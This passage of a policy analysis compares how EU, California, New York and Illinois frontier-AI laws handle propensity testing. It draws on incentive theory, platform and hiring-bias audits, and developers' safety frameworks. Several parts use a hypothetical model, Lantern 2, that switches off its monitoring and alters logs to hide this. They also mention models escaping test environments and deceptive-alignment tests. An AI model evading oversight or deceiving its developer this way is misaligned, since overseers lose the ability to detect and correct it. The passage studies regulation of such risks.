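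The act doesn't require companies to measure a model's propensities. The framework's thresholds concern whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and the safeguards follow from that assessment, so a company can choose them after testing only capabilities. If tests show that Lantern 2 can switch off its monitoring, the company can install a second monitor without finding out how often the model would try to disable the first.

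Subject 10, on internal use, comes closest to a propensity requirement. The company has to describe how it assesses and manages the risk that a model gets around oversight while the company's own staff are using it. Behavioural tests would be a natural way to assess this risk, but the company could instead argue that the model is too weak to get around oversight. Once that is no longer true, it could describe its access limits and logging. Subject 10 also covers only catastrophic risks, so if Lantern 2 regularly disabled its monitoring to finish tasks faster, this would matter only if it could foreseeably lead to harm on the scale set by the definition.

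The incident rules go further in one respect. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control that causes death or injury, for which one injured person is enough

The fourth kind covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

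This clause describes a narrow propensity without using the word. Suppose Lantern 2, while fixing code for its developer's staff, turns off a monitor and alters the log to hide this. The company must report the episode if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it makes the first judgement on that. The company doesn't have to report the same behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. The clause also doesn't apply if the model deceives a customer, because it covers only deception of the developer.

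The exemption for tests makes sense, because without it the companies that looked hardest for deception would have the most to report. But the clause doesn't require companies to look for deception. The reporting deadline runs from discovery, and a company that barely monitors its internal use will discover less.

### Harms outside the definition

SB 53 leaves out nearly all societal risks. It does not cover an election assistant that invents a candidate's withdrawal, even if the story changes the election result, because nobody dies, no property is lost, and inventing news is not on the law's list of conduct. A deliberate campaign to manipulate voters falls outside the law for the same reasons. The closest item on the list is theft by false pretences, which would cover an unsupervised model that defrauded people of $1 billion in a single incident.

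Discrimination isn't covered either. Suppose thousands of employers screen applicants with Lantern 2, and its bias costs rejected applicants more than $1 billion in wages. The sum is large enough, but lost wages are hard to describe as lost property, the losses come from thousands of separate decisions, and the list doesn't include bias.

The single-incident rule matters most for mental health. If 60 people died by suicide in one year after long conversations with a chatbot, the total would exceed the act's threshold, but the deaths would almost certainly count as separate incidents. Emotional dependence that causes no physical injury fits the definition even less.

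The expert report behind SB 53 considered a wider range of dangers. It named misinformation campaigns alongside cyberattacks and bioweapons, according to *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

California has dealt with some other harms through separate laws. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 1119 adds protections for minors who use companion chatbots and requires independent child-safety audits of the operators. SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

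These laws leave the same gap that CDT found in EU law. They do not require the company that trained a model to measure or reduce the model's bias unless that company also runs the product.

### A duty to describe and comply

SB 53 requires each developer to describe its own approach in a framework and then follow it, so the law requires a propensity test only if the developer has promised one. A complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex relies on this duty to follow the framework. If the framework for Lantern 2 promises only to "consider relevant behavioural evidence", it is hard to see what the Attorney General could enforce.

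A company can also withdraw a promise by publishing a revised framework with a justification. These rules give companies a reason to draft vaguely, and a cautious lawyer would probably recommend doing so.

The design grew out of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required third-party audits and shutdown mechanisms and made developers liable for catastrophic harm, according to Lawfare. Newsom objected that it would impose a blanket restriction and was out of step with the pace of technological change. Critics had also called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

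Newsom then convened the experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on an ethos of "trust but verify". In July 2025, SB 53's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, announced amendments that drew on the report. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, repeats the phrase "trust but verify".

The fullest defence of this approach is *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It starts from an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that a government acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Because companies hold much of the relevant expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it,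 and government bodies check their claims.

Two of the writers, Singer and Phillips-Robins, had made a similar case a year earlier in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), which presented the act as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

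This argument is somewhat persuasive for propensities. There was no agreed way to measure them when SB 53 passed, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues published their scoring method only in 2026. A list of required tests written by legislators in 2025 would probably have consisted of capability tests, and companies might have treated it as complete.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, contrasts SB 53 with the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators had passed earlier that year. That bill required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, so the state would have had some recourse against a company that failed to protect the public. The group wanted any federal law to let agencies set formal standards, including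 minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them.

It also objected that SB 53 is hard to update. The act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. That review does not cover the list of catastrophic harms, and only the legislature can change any part of the act.

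Other critics attribute the gaps to lobbying. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after pressure from the technology industry. The official record supports at least the claim that the bill was weakened. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection list the concessions made "to address opposition concerns". The legislature dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and made assessments of internal use non-public.

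These cuts mostly affected the "verify" half of the bargain. SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect a model or order a particular test. The evidence argument can also support requiring common tests, because officials can't easily compare results, and so learn less about risks, when every company chooses its own tests. The fast pace of the science is a good reason to keep tests out of the statute, but a weaker reason to deny an agency the power to require them and revise the list every year.

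### New York and Illinois

New York will not apply the version of the RAISE Act that Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a narrower version, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* explains, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then brought it even closer to California's SB 53. The amendment repeals the original article and substitutes one that follows SB 53 almost word for word, without the duty to avoid releasing models with unreasonable risks.

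Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two states' laws. The details of Illinois's framework and incident rules below follow the state Senate's version of the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

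| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Same wording as California |
| Specific propensity tests | None | None | None |
| Elections, discrimination, mental health | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
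| Deceiving the developer | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, of compliance |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

New York's most useful addition is a power to make rules. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could plausibly use this power to make developers publish what they know about deceptive behaviour. Using it for discrimination would be harder, because the law's purpose is to deal with catastrophic risk. The office must also agree to the timetable for summaries of internal use, whereas in California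 the developer sets it.

California and New York have no equivalent to Illinois's audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes. Under the Senate's text, the auditor must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and can see unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes the report with redactions.

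In an audit like this, the auditor compares a company's conduct with the law and with the company's own framework. The law would not mention a propensity test, so the audit could catch a company that skipped one only if the company had promised the test in its framework.

### Amendments and federal pre-emption

California does not appear to have amended SB 53 in 2026, although OpenAI and others have called for changes. It did pass two laws on who may check AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 provides for the state to designate private bodies, called independent verification organisations, as competent to assess AI risks. The responsible agency has until 1 January 2028 to take the required steps, according to CalMatters' *SB 813*. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party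 checks* describes the scheme as voluntary. Neither law adds propensities or societal risks to what developers must assess under SB 53.

Recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November 2026 could lead to a much larger change. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards, which would reverse SB 53's central choice to leave them to the companies. Independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

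The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 included both outside checks and shutdown mechanisms. The governor's office now points to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. These are failures of behaviour as much as of capability, so state-set standards would be an obvious place for propensity tests. But the announcement doesn't specify any. It focuses on containment and catastrophic harm, and its proposals don't mention discrimination or elections. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

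Congress could still override all three states. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but no federal statute on frontier models has pre-empted it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order does not by itself cancel a state statute. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a push by states to build a national framework in place of federal rules. WilmerHale reports that the heads of leading AI companies met Trump in Washington in September 2026 and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation. Newsom has asked Congress either to adopt California's framework or to treat it as a minimum that states may exceed.

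California and New York can let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. The Illinois Senate's text would let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the whole act, but only if that rule also required independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the act.

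## Why mandated assessment can turn into paperwork: theory and earlier mandates

The EU and state rules let developers choose most of their own tests, and officials learn about those tests mainly from what the developers write. Companies have faced similar duties over job discrimination, pollution and harmful content online. Some measured carefully, while others produced little more than paperwork. Economists and sociologists have tried to explain the difference.

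### Two kinds of test, one team

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how to reward someone who has several tasks when only some of them are easy to measure. One example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly, because a reward for one task draws time away from the others.

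A simplified version of their model fits a developer that can test both capabilities and propensities. Let e_c be the effort it puts into capability tests and e_p the effort it puts into propensity tests. Each unit of effort earns a reward, a_c or a_p, which stands for everything the company gains from the work, such as a regulator's approval or happier customers. The effort costs the company

½(e_c² + e_p² + 2k·e_c·e_p)

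where k, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two kinds of test compete for the same staff and computing power. The company picks the efforts that give it the largest reward after subtracting this cost. The solution takes four steps:

1. If the company runs no propensity tests, it gains a_c·e_c − ½e_c², which is largest when e_c = a_c.
2. The first small amount of propensity testing earns a_p per unit. It costs k·e_c per unit, because it takes people and computers away from capability tests. Since e_c = a_c, this cost equals k·a_c.
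3. The company therefore does no propensity testing until a_p exceeds k·a_c.
4. Beyond that point, it raises each effort until the last unit costs as much as it earns, so a_c = e_c + k·e_p and a_p = e_p + k·e_c. Solving these equations gives e_p = (a_p − k·a_c)/(1 − k²) and e_c = (a_c − k·a_p)/(1 − k²).

To illustrate with invented numbers, let k = 0.5 and a_c = 1. The company then runs propensity tests only if their reward, a_p, exceeds 0.5. If a_p = 0.2, the company chooses e_p = 0 and e_c = 1. If a_p = 0.8, it chooses e_p = 0.4 and e_c = 0.8. Doubling a_p from 0.2 to 0.4 changes neither choice, so a weak duty may have no effect.

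A regulator that can't raise the reward for propensity tests (a_p) could instead reduce the reward for capability tests (a_c). In the example, cutting a_c from 1 to 0.2 while a_p stays at 0.2 produces some propensity testing, but the effort on each kind of test is only about 0.13. People worried about biological weapons would object to losing that much capability testing.

It would be better to reduce k. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that the two kinds of task don't compete for the same person's time. A developer could do this by giving propensity tests to a separate team with its own budget, or to outside evaluators. If k falls to 0, even a reward of 0.2 produces an effort of 0.2.

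Work on one kind of test may also make the other easier, which would make k negative. For instance, the same simulated office network can show whether an AI model can switch off its monitoring and whether it does so unasked. In that case, rewards for capability tests would encourage propensity tests too. The theoretical model can't show how often this happens, and k probably differs by risk. Testing an AI model in conversations with simulated voters, for example, has little in common with testing its knowledge of viruses.

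### When the regulator sees only the report

Suppose the two competing tasks are measuring propensities well and writing reports about them, and the regulator can judge only the reports. Without a legal requirement, the company would still measure a little, because customers dislike a model that lies to them. If measurement is worth 0.2 per unit to the company for this reason, it puts in an effort of 0.2. A new law then makes each unit of report-writing worth 1. With k still at 0.5, measurement would have to be worth more than 0.5 per unit for the company to continue it, so the company stops the little measurement it did before the law and only writes reports.

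This result holds only if the company can write an acceptable report without measuring anything. The Code's reporting duties make that harder by requiring scores, methods and sample outputs for the evaluations a developer runs. A developer could still run a poor evaluation and document it well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude, more radically, that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no incentives and relies on people's willingness to do some good work anyway. The regulatory equivalent would be to leave propensity testing to companies' own motives. That argument is reasonable where the customer suffers from the bad behaviour and can complain or leave, but much weaker where the harm falls on outsiders, such as voters who read a false report that the customer willingly published.

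Noisy measures also make penalties depend partly on luck. This exposes the company to risk, which a regulator has to weigh against the extra effort the penalty encourages. For a task that competes with no other, the best reward in the Holmstrom–Milgrom model is B/(1 + r·c·σ²). B is the value of one more unit of effort, r is the company's dislike of risk, c is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If B, r and c all equal 1, a variance of 0.25 gives a reward of 0.8, while a variance of 4 gives 0.2.

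If the tests compete as in the earlier example and are equally valuable, and only the propensity measure is noisy, the regulator does best to give up on propensity tests entirely when that noise has a variance of 4. Large companies may not be very averse to risk, but Holmstrom and Milgrom note that measurement error can impose similar costs on parties that aren't risk-averse. On this account, better propensity tests would inform developers and also make it sensible for regulators to attach consequences to the results.

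### Symbols and audit trails

The economic model assumes that everyone knows what compliance means. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when the law leaves this unclear. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which discusses her 1992 article, explains that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't clearly define it, so employers had to work out how to comply. Many appointed equal-opportunity officers, wrote policies and set up grievance procedures. Edelman called these "symbolic structures", which showed a commitment to the law whether or not they changed whom a company hired or promoted. In later work, she found that judges came to treat such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking how well they worked.

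Edelman expected this pattern where a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures more than results, and is weakly enforced. Words such as "appropriate" in the Code and "approaches" in SB 53 fit the first two conditions fairly well. The theory predicts that safety committees and frameworks will spread quickly, and that officials will gradually accept common industry practice as the meaning of the law. This can happen without bad faith, because compliance staff may sincerely believe in the procedures they design.

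*The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting scholar Michael Power, argues that auditors check an organisation's own controls because checking its work directly is expensive and often needs expertise they lack. Power described two responses to this kind of audit. Some organisations keep the audit separate from their real work, so it changes little. Others reorganise the work so that it leaves a trail an auditor can follow. An AI developer that reorganised its work in this way might prefer a fixed set of questions with a single score to weeks of open-ended testing, even if open-ended testing would find more.

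### Four signs of box-ticking

These theories suggest four signs that outsiders can look for:

1. *No result would change anything.* The company doesn't say which result would make it delay, restrict or alter a model, and no decision visibly follows from a test.
2. *The report describes a procedure but gives no measurement.* It rates a risk as "medium", for example, without a rate, a sample size or a method that someone else could check.
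3. *The awkward cases are missing.* The company uses its discretion to exclude the risks on which it might do badly, or publishes only favourable results.
4. *The documents improve and the tests don't.* Reports become longer and better organised each year, but contain no new evidence.

Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A developer whose model passes every test has no reason to change course, and a confidential report may contain the numbers that a public one leaves out. The strongest sign is that no result would change a decision, since that is close to the definition of box-ticking, but it is also the hardest to see from outside. Several signs together, over more than one year, are much better evidence than any single one.

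### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest precedent, because it makes the largest online platforms and search engines assess many of the societal risks that the Code leaves to developers' judgement. *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement* (Sullivan, 2025) describes the four areas they must assess: illegal content, fundamental rights, civic discourse and elections, and a broad group that includes public health, the protection of minors and mental well-being. Each company must also reduce the risks it finds and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. The first 19 services published their reports in late 2024.

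*Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by ECNL, a civil-society group in The Hague, compares the 2023, 2024 and 2025 assessments of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, concentrating on fundamental rights. Each assessment was more than 100 pages long. They became easier to read after the first year, and most gained a section on fundamental rights, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in their content. Raul Arning, of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, reports the same lack of improvement on elections and civic discourse between the first and second published sets.

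In its 2025 report, TikTok rated the remaining risk to fundamental rights as a whole "medium", without saying which rights its service affected most or how it had reached that rating. X sorted risks into three tiers but didn't disclose the criteria for each. Facebook listed ways its filters "can" restrict lawful speech but didn't say how often they had done so that year.

The companies had relevant data on appeals. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 moderation decisions after 483,750 complaints, or about 51%. TikTok restored roughly 1.3 million items after more than 3 million complaints, while reporting that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate. ECNL found no serious discussion of either reversal rate in the companies' risk assessments. People mostly appeal when they think they have a case, so these rates don't show that half of all decisions were wrong. But a company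 that wanted to understand its effect on free expression would surely start by examining them.

X made the opposite mistake when it took a low rate of overturned appeals to indicate about 99% accuracy. It reported that users appealed about 2% of its "restricted reach" labels and that it overturned 1% of those appeals. That rate doesn't measure the accuracy of the 98% of labels that nobody appealed.

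ECNL and Liberties are campaigning organisations, and ECNL judged the reports partly against its own recommendations. Sullivan, who heads an industry partnership on online safety, is more sympathetic to the companies but agrees with some of the diagnosis. Sullivan argues that the reports were defensive because companies knew that other governments and litigants would read them, and because the Commission had declined to explain what a good assessment should contain. Sullivan also found the product descriptions useful, such as Apple's explanation of the App Store from both the user's and the software developer's side. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* was harsher about the first round, finding too little on how platform design creates risk and too few details of data, metrics and methods.

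### What the platforms' auditors checked

An audit could have corrected some of this. Zornetta (2026) points out in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that the DSA's auditors had no standards comparable to those financial auditors use, which took decades to develop. According to Sullivan, the audited company often had to specify the detailed requirements that the auditor then applied.

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round audit reports, 17 of them by EY, Deloitte and KPMG. On systemic risks, auditors mostly checked that a documented process existed and that the company had linked each risk to some safeguard, as Power's theory predicts. For example, at least three auditors looked at the rule that a platform must assess any new feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks before launching it. They recommended clearer internal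 policies on when to do this, but none of the three said whether a particular feature should have been assessed.

The auditors of four platforms under investigation by the Commission (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) gave no opinion on the platforms' systemic-risk duties. They followed industry guidance, whose rationale was that the Commission might have evidence the auditors hadn't seen. Only X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on these duties. Among other problems, X told FTI it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but never produced one. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's open investigation, and hired a different firm for the next year. The new auditor, BDO, withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating.

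However, some evidence suggests that mandated audits can improve compliance. A European Commission official considered the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act largely a success and said that many companies were already correcting themselves (Bertuzzi, 2024). KPMG (2026), which carries out such audits, reports that negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% of the total between the first and second years, while positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%.

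That is weak evidence of better assessments. The positive, negative and mixed opinions add up to 100% in each year, so KPMG apparently left out the withheld ones. An auditor who declines to judge a failing company would then make the trend look better. Auditors were also quite willing to find fault when they had a clear standard. In the second year, 43% of reports gave a negative opinion on the easily checked rule about promptly telling users what has happened to their complaints and how to seek redress. In the first year, only one of 19 companies received a negative opinion on systemic risk, where there was little agreement on what counted as failure.

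The assessment duty has changed at least one product. TikTok launched a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, but it had not assessed the scheme's risks first, and it withdrew the scheme from the EU after the Commission intervened. The Commission could act quickly because it was easy to prove that the assessment was missing. It has found the quality of assessments harder to challenge. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules, but its investigation into X's handling of systemic risks was still open.

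Much of this probably carries over to AI models. The Code also relies on companies to set criteria, and companies will write their public summaries just as defensively. The Code may produce even less on societal risks than the DSA, which at least forbids companies to drop elections or fundamental rights from the list. Illinois's compliance audits most closely resemble the DSA's. Both laws require auditors to be independent, but X still replaced an auditor that had criticized it under the DSA.

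Outside researchers can check an AI model's behaviour more easily than a recommender system's. They can run thousands of test conversations with a public model and compare the results with the developer's report, but they can't easily rerun YouTube's recommendations for the whole of Europe. This advantage doesn't extend to checking the model's effects on people.

### Bias audits in New York City

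New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is a much more specific mandate. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit tests how a tool treats different groups, which for an AI model would be called a propensity test.

The law also requires the auditor to calculate an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Federal officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

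Few employers published an audit or a notice. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of 391 employers' websites by 155 students in the autumn of 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

Employers that published no report may still have complied with the law. It covers an employer only if its tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Two companies could use the same software and reach opposite answers. Of 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues' enquiries, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. An outsider can't tell from a missing report whether the employer should have published one, a problem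 Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, attributes much of the problem to industry lobbying that narrowed the definition of a covered tool.

The first published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves's team that many hiring tools, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then decided not to post the results. Employers had a reason to withhold poor results, since a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone sue them.

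In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. The results in this larger collection look less favourable, with 53% of the audits containing at least one ratio below 0.8. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, but some employers clearly did publish unfavourable results.

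The audits also had serious technical faults. When there was too little historical data, the law allowed auditors to use "test data", and in at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such an audit can follow the required format without revealing anything about the tool. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. To see how this could affect the results, Gerchick and colleagues supposed that all x unidentified applicants belonged to one group. If the tool had selected s of that group's n known applicants, the group's true selection rate would lie between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

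In the example above, suppose the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If they were all women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, so the true impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2 when the reported ratio is 0.8. On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the published ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28% might be.

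The city's enforcement was hardly better. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the New York State Comptroller's review of that enforcement over the two years to June 2025. City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer.

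The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to find out why it received so few complaints or to look systematically for unreported violations.

The EU and California define covered models largely by computing power, so developers have less room to deny that they are covered. Null compliance can still arise with particular risks. If a developer's public summary doesn't mention discrimination, for example, outsiders can't tell whether the company tested for it, judged that it wasn't a systemic risk, or never considered it.

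Local Law 144 also suggests that writing a propensity test into law, as state-set standards in California might do, may not solve the problem. New York City chose a clear measure, required independent auditors and made the results public. That wasn't enough, because employers could decide that they were exempt, the law attached no consequences to a bad result, and hardly anyone checked. A general-purpose model would also need many such tests, since how it ranks job applicants reveals little about how it talks to a distressed teenager.

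### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, changing who paid the auditors improved both the audits and the factories. The state required plants with high pollution potential to submit an independent environmental audit every year. Before the change, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do under the DSA and Local Law 144.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's regulator. Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements and, in the second year, paid the auditors more for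 accurate readings.

Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, especially the dirtiest ones. Because the experiment assigned plants to the new system at random, it provides stronger causal evidence than anything available on the DSA or Local Law 144. The result also fits the multitask model, because the experimenters could observe the quality of a measurement and therefore reward it. The same legal duty had produced mostly worthless documents when the plants hired their own auditors.

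Random assignment and central payment would be easy to copy. A state could charge developers a fee and choose their auditors itself, which would have prevented X from changing its auditor. Repeat measurements would also work for some propensity tests. If a developer says its model invented election news in two of 10,000 conversations, an official with access to the same version could run another 10,000. The AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate models itself, but only in certain circumstances.

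Rerunning a test would catch a developer that misreported its result, but it wouldn't show whether the test resembled real use. Gujarat's inspectors also had a legal limit for each pollutant, whereas neither the EU nor any of the three states has set a limit on how often a model may deceive people. Effects on society are even harder to recheck. An engineer can measure a chimney again the following week, but an official who doubts a developer's estimate of how many voters its model misled would need a new study, probably after the election.

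## What developers' published documents show

Outsiders can't see the Model Reports, so they rely on companies' safety frameworks and on system cards, which report the tests on a particular model. Recent system cards describe many tests of how models behave, but the frameworks, which are supposed to define which test results would matter, still base their limits almost entirely on capability. None of the five frameworks compared below has a limit for discrimination, invented election news or harm to mental health.

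### Practice when the Code arrived

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025) compares the third draft of the Code, measure by measure, with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most measures, Stelling and colleagues found relevant passages from at least five companies.

This finding and CSET's view that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice can both be right, although they seem to conflict. A relevant passage shows only that a company had written something on the subject, not that it did everything the draft called for. The five companies with a passage on one measure may also not be the same five that had one on the next.

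The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the frameworks of eight companies, as they stood in November 2025, with the Code. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, could find no public framework for three of the eight, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta published their current frameworks between April and July 2025, just before the EU duties began. Anthropic's thresholds covered weapons and a model's ability to do AI research. OpenAI used two levels, "High" and "Critical", for abilities that would make severe harm more likely. Meta's three levels depended on how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and the company would stop development at the highest level.

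The Code requires tiers to be measurable, but the published ones mostly weren't. The Future of Life Institute found no clear mapping from Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds to particular tests or scores. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It shared its list of worrying weapons-related abilities only with selected organisations. There are decent security reasons for withholding the list, but without it outsiders can't tell what result would have met the threshold.

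The Future of Life Institute compared how companies drew out their models' full abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported methods such as extra computing time and repeated attempts, mostly for tests of hacking and weapons knowledge. The institute found no mention of such methods for Meta's Llama 4 or xAI's Grok 4.

Even tests named after behaviours could be measuring capabilities. Google DeepMind reported 50 retries in its tests for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its developer didn't intend. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). Repeated attempts are a sensible way to find out whether a model can do something, but a single success among them gives little information about how often the model would do it.

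### What the frameworks set limits on

The table shows which companies had a threshold or acceptance criterion for each kind of risk in November 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed the Code, but the Future of Life Institute did not include them in its comparison.

| Company and framework | Code's safety chapter | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control | Any propensity | Other societal risk |
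|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Signed | None | Ability to do AI research; an autonomy checkpoint | None | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Signed | None | Ability to do AI research | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Signed | Exploratory threshold | Ability to do AI research; two exploratory levels of "instrumental reasoning" | None | None |
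| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Signed (this chapter only) | None | Dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 | The same dishonesty rate | None |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) | Refused | None | None | None | None |

Signing the Code made less difference than one might expect. The Code requires every signatory to define a tier for harmful manipulation, but of the four signatories in the table, only Google DeepMind had published anything like one. Article 55 still binds Meta, which refused to sign.

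Google DeepMind's framework changed the most. Version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the EU duties began, introduced the manipulation threshold. It also split the threshold for AI research into one for models that speed up progress and one for models that could replace a whole research team. The previous version already had the two levels of instrumental reasoning, which concern whether a model can reason well enough to undermine human control. The company would monitor the model automatically at the first level but had not yet decided what to do at the second.

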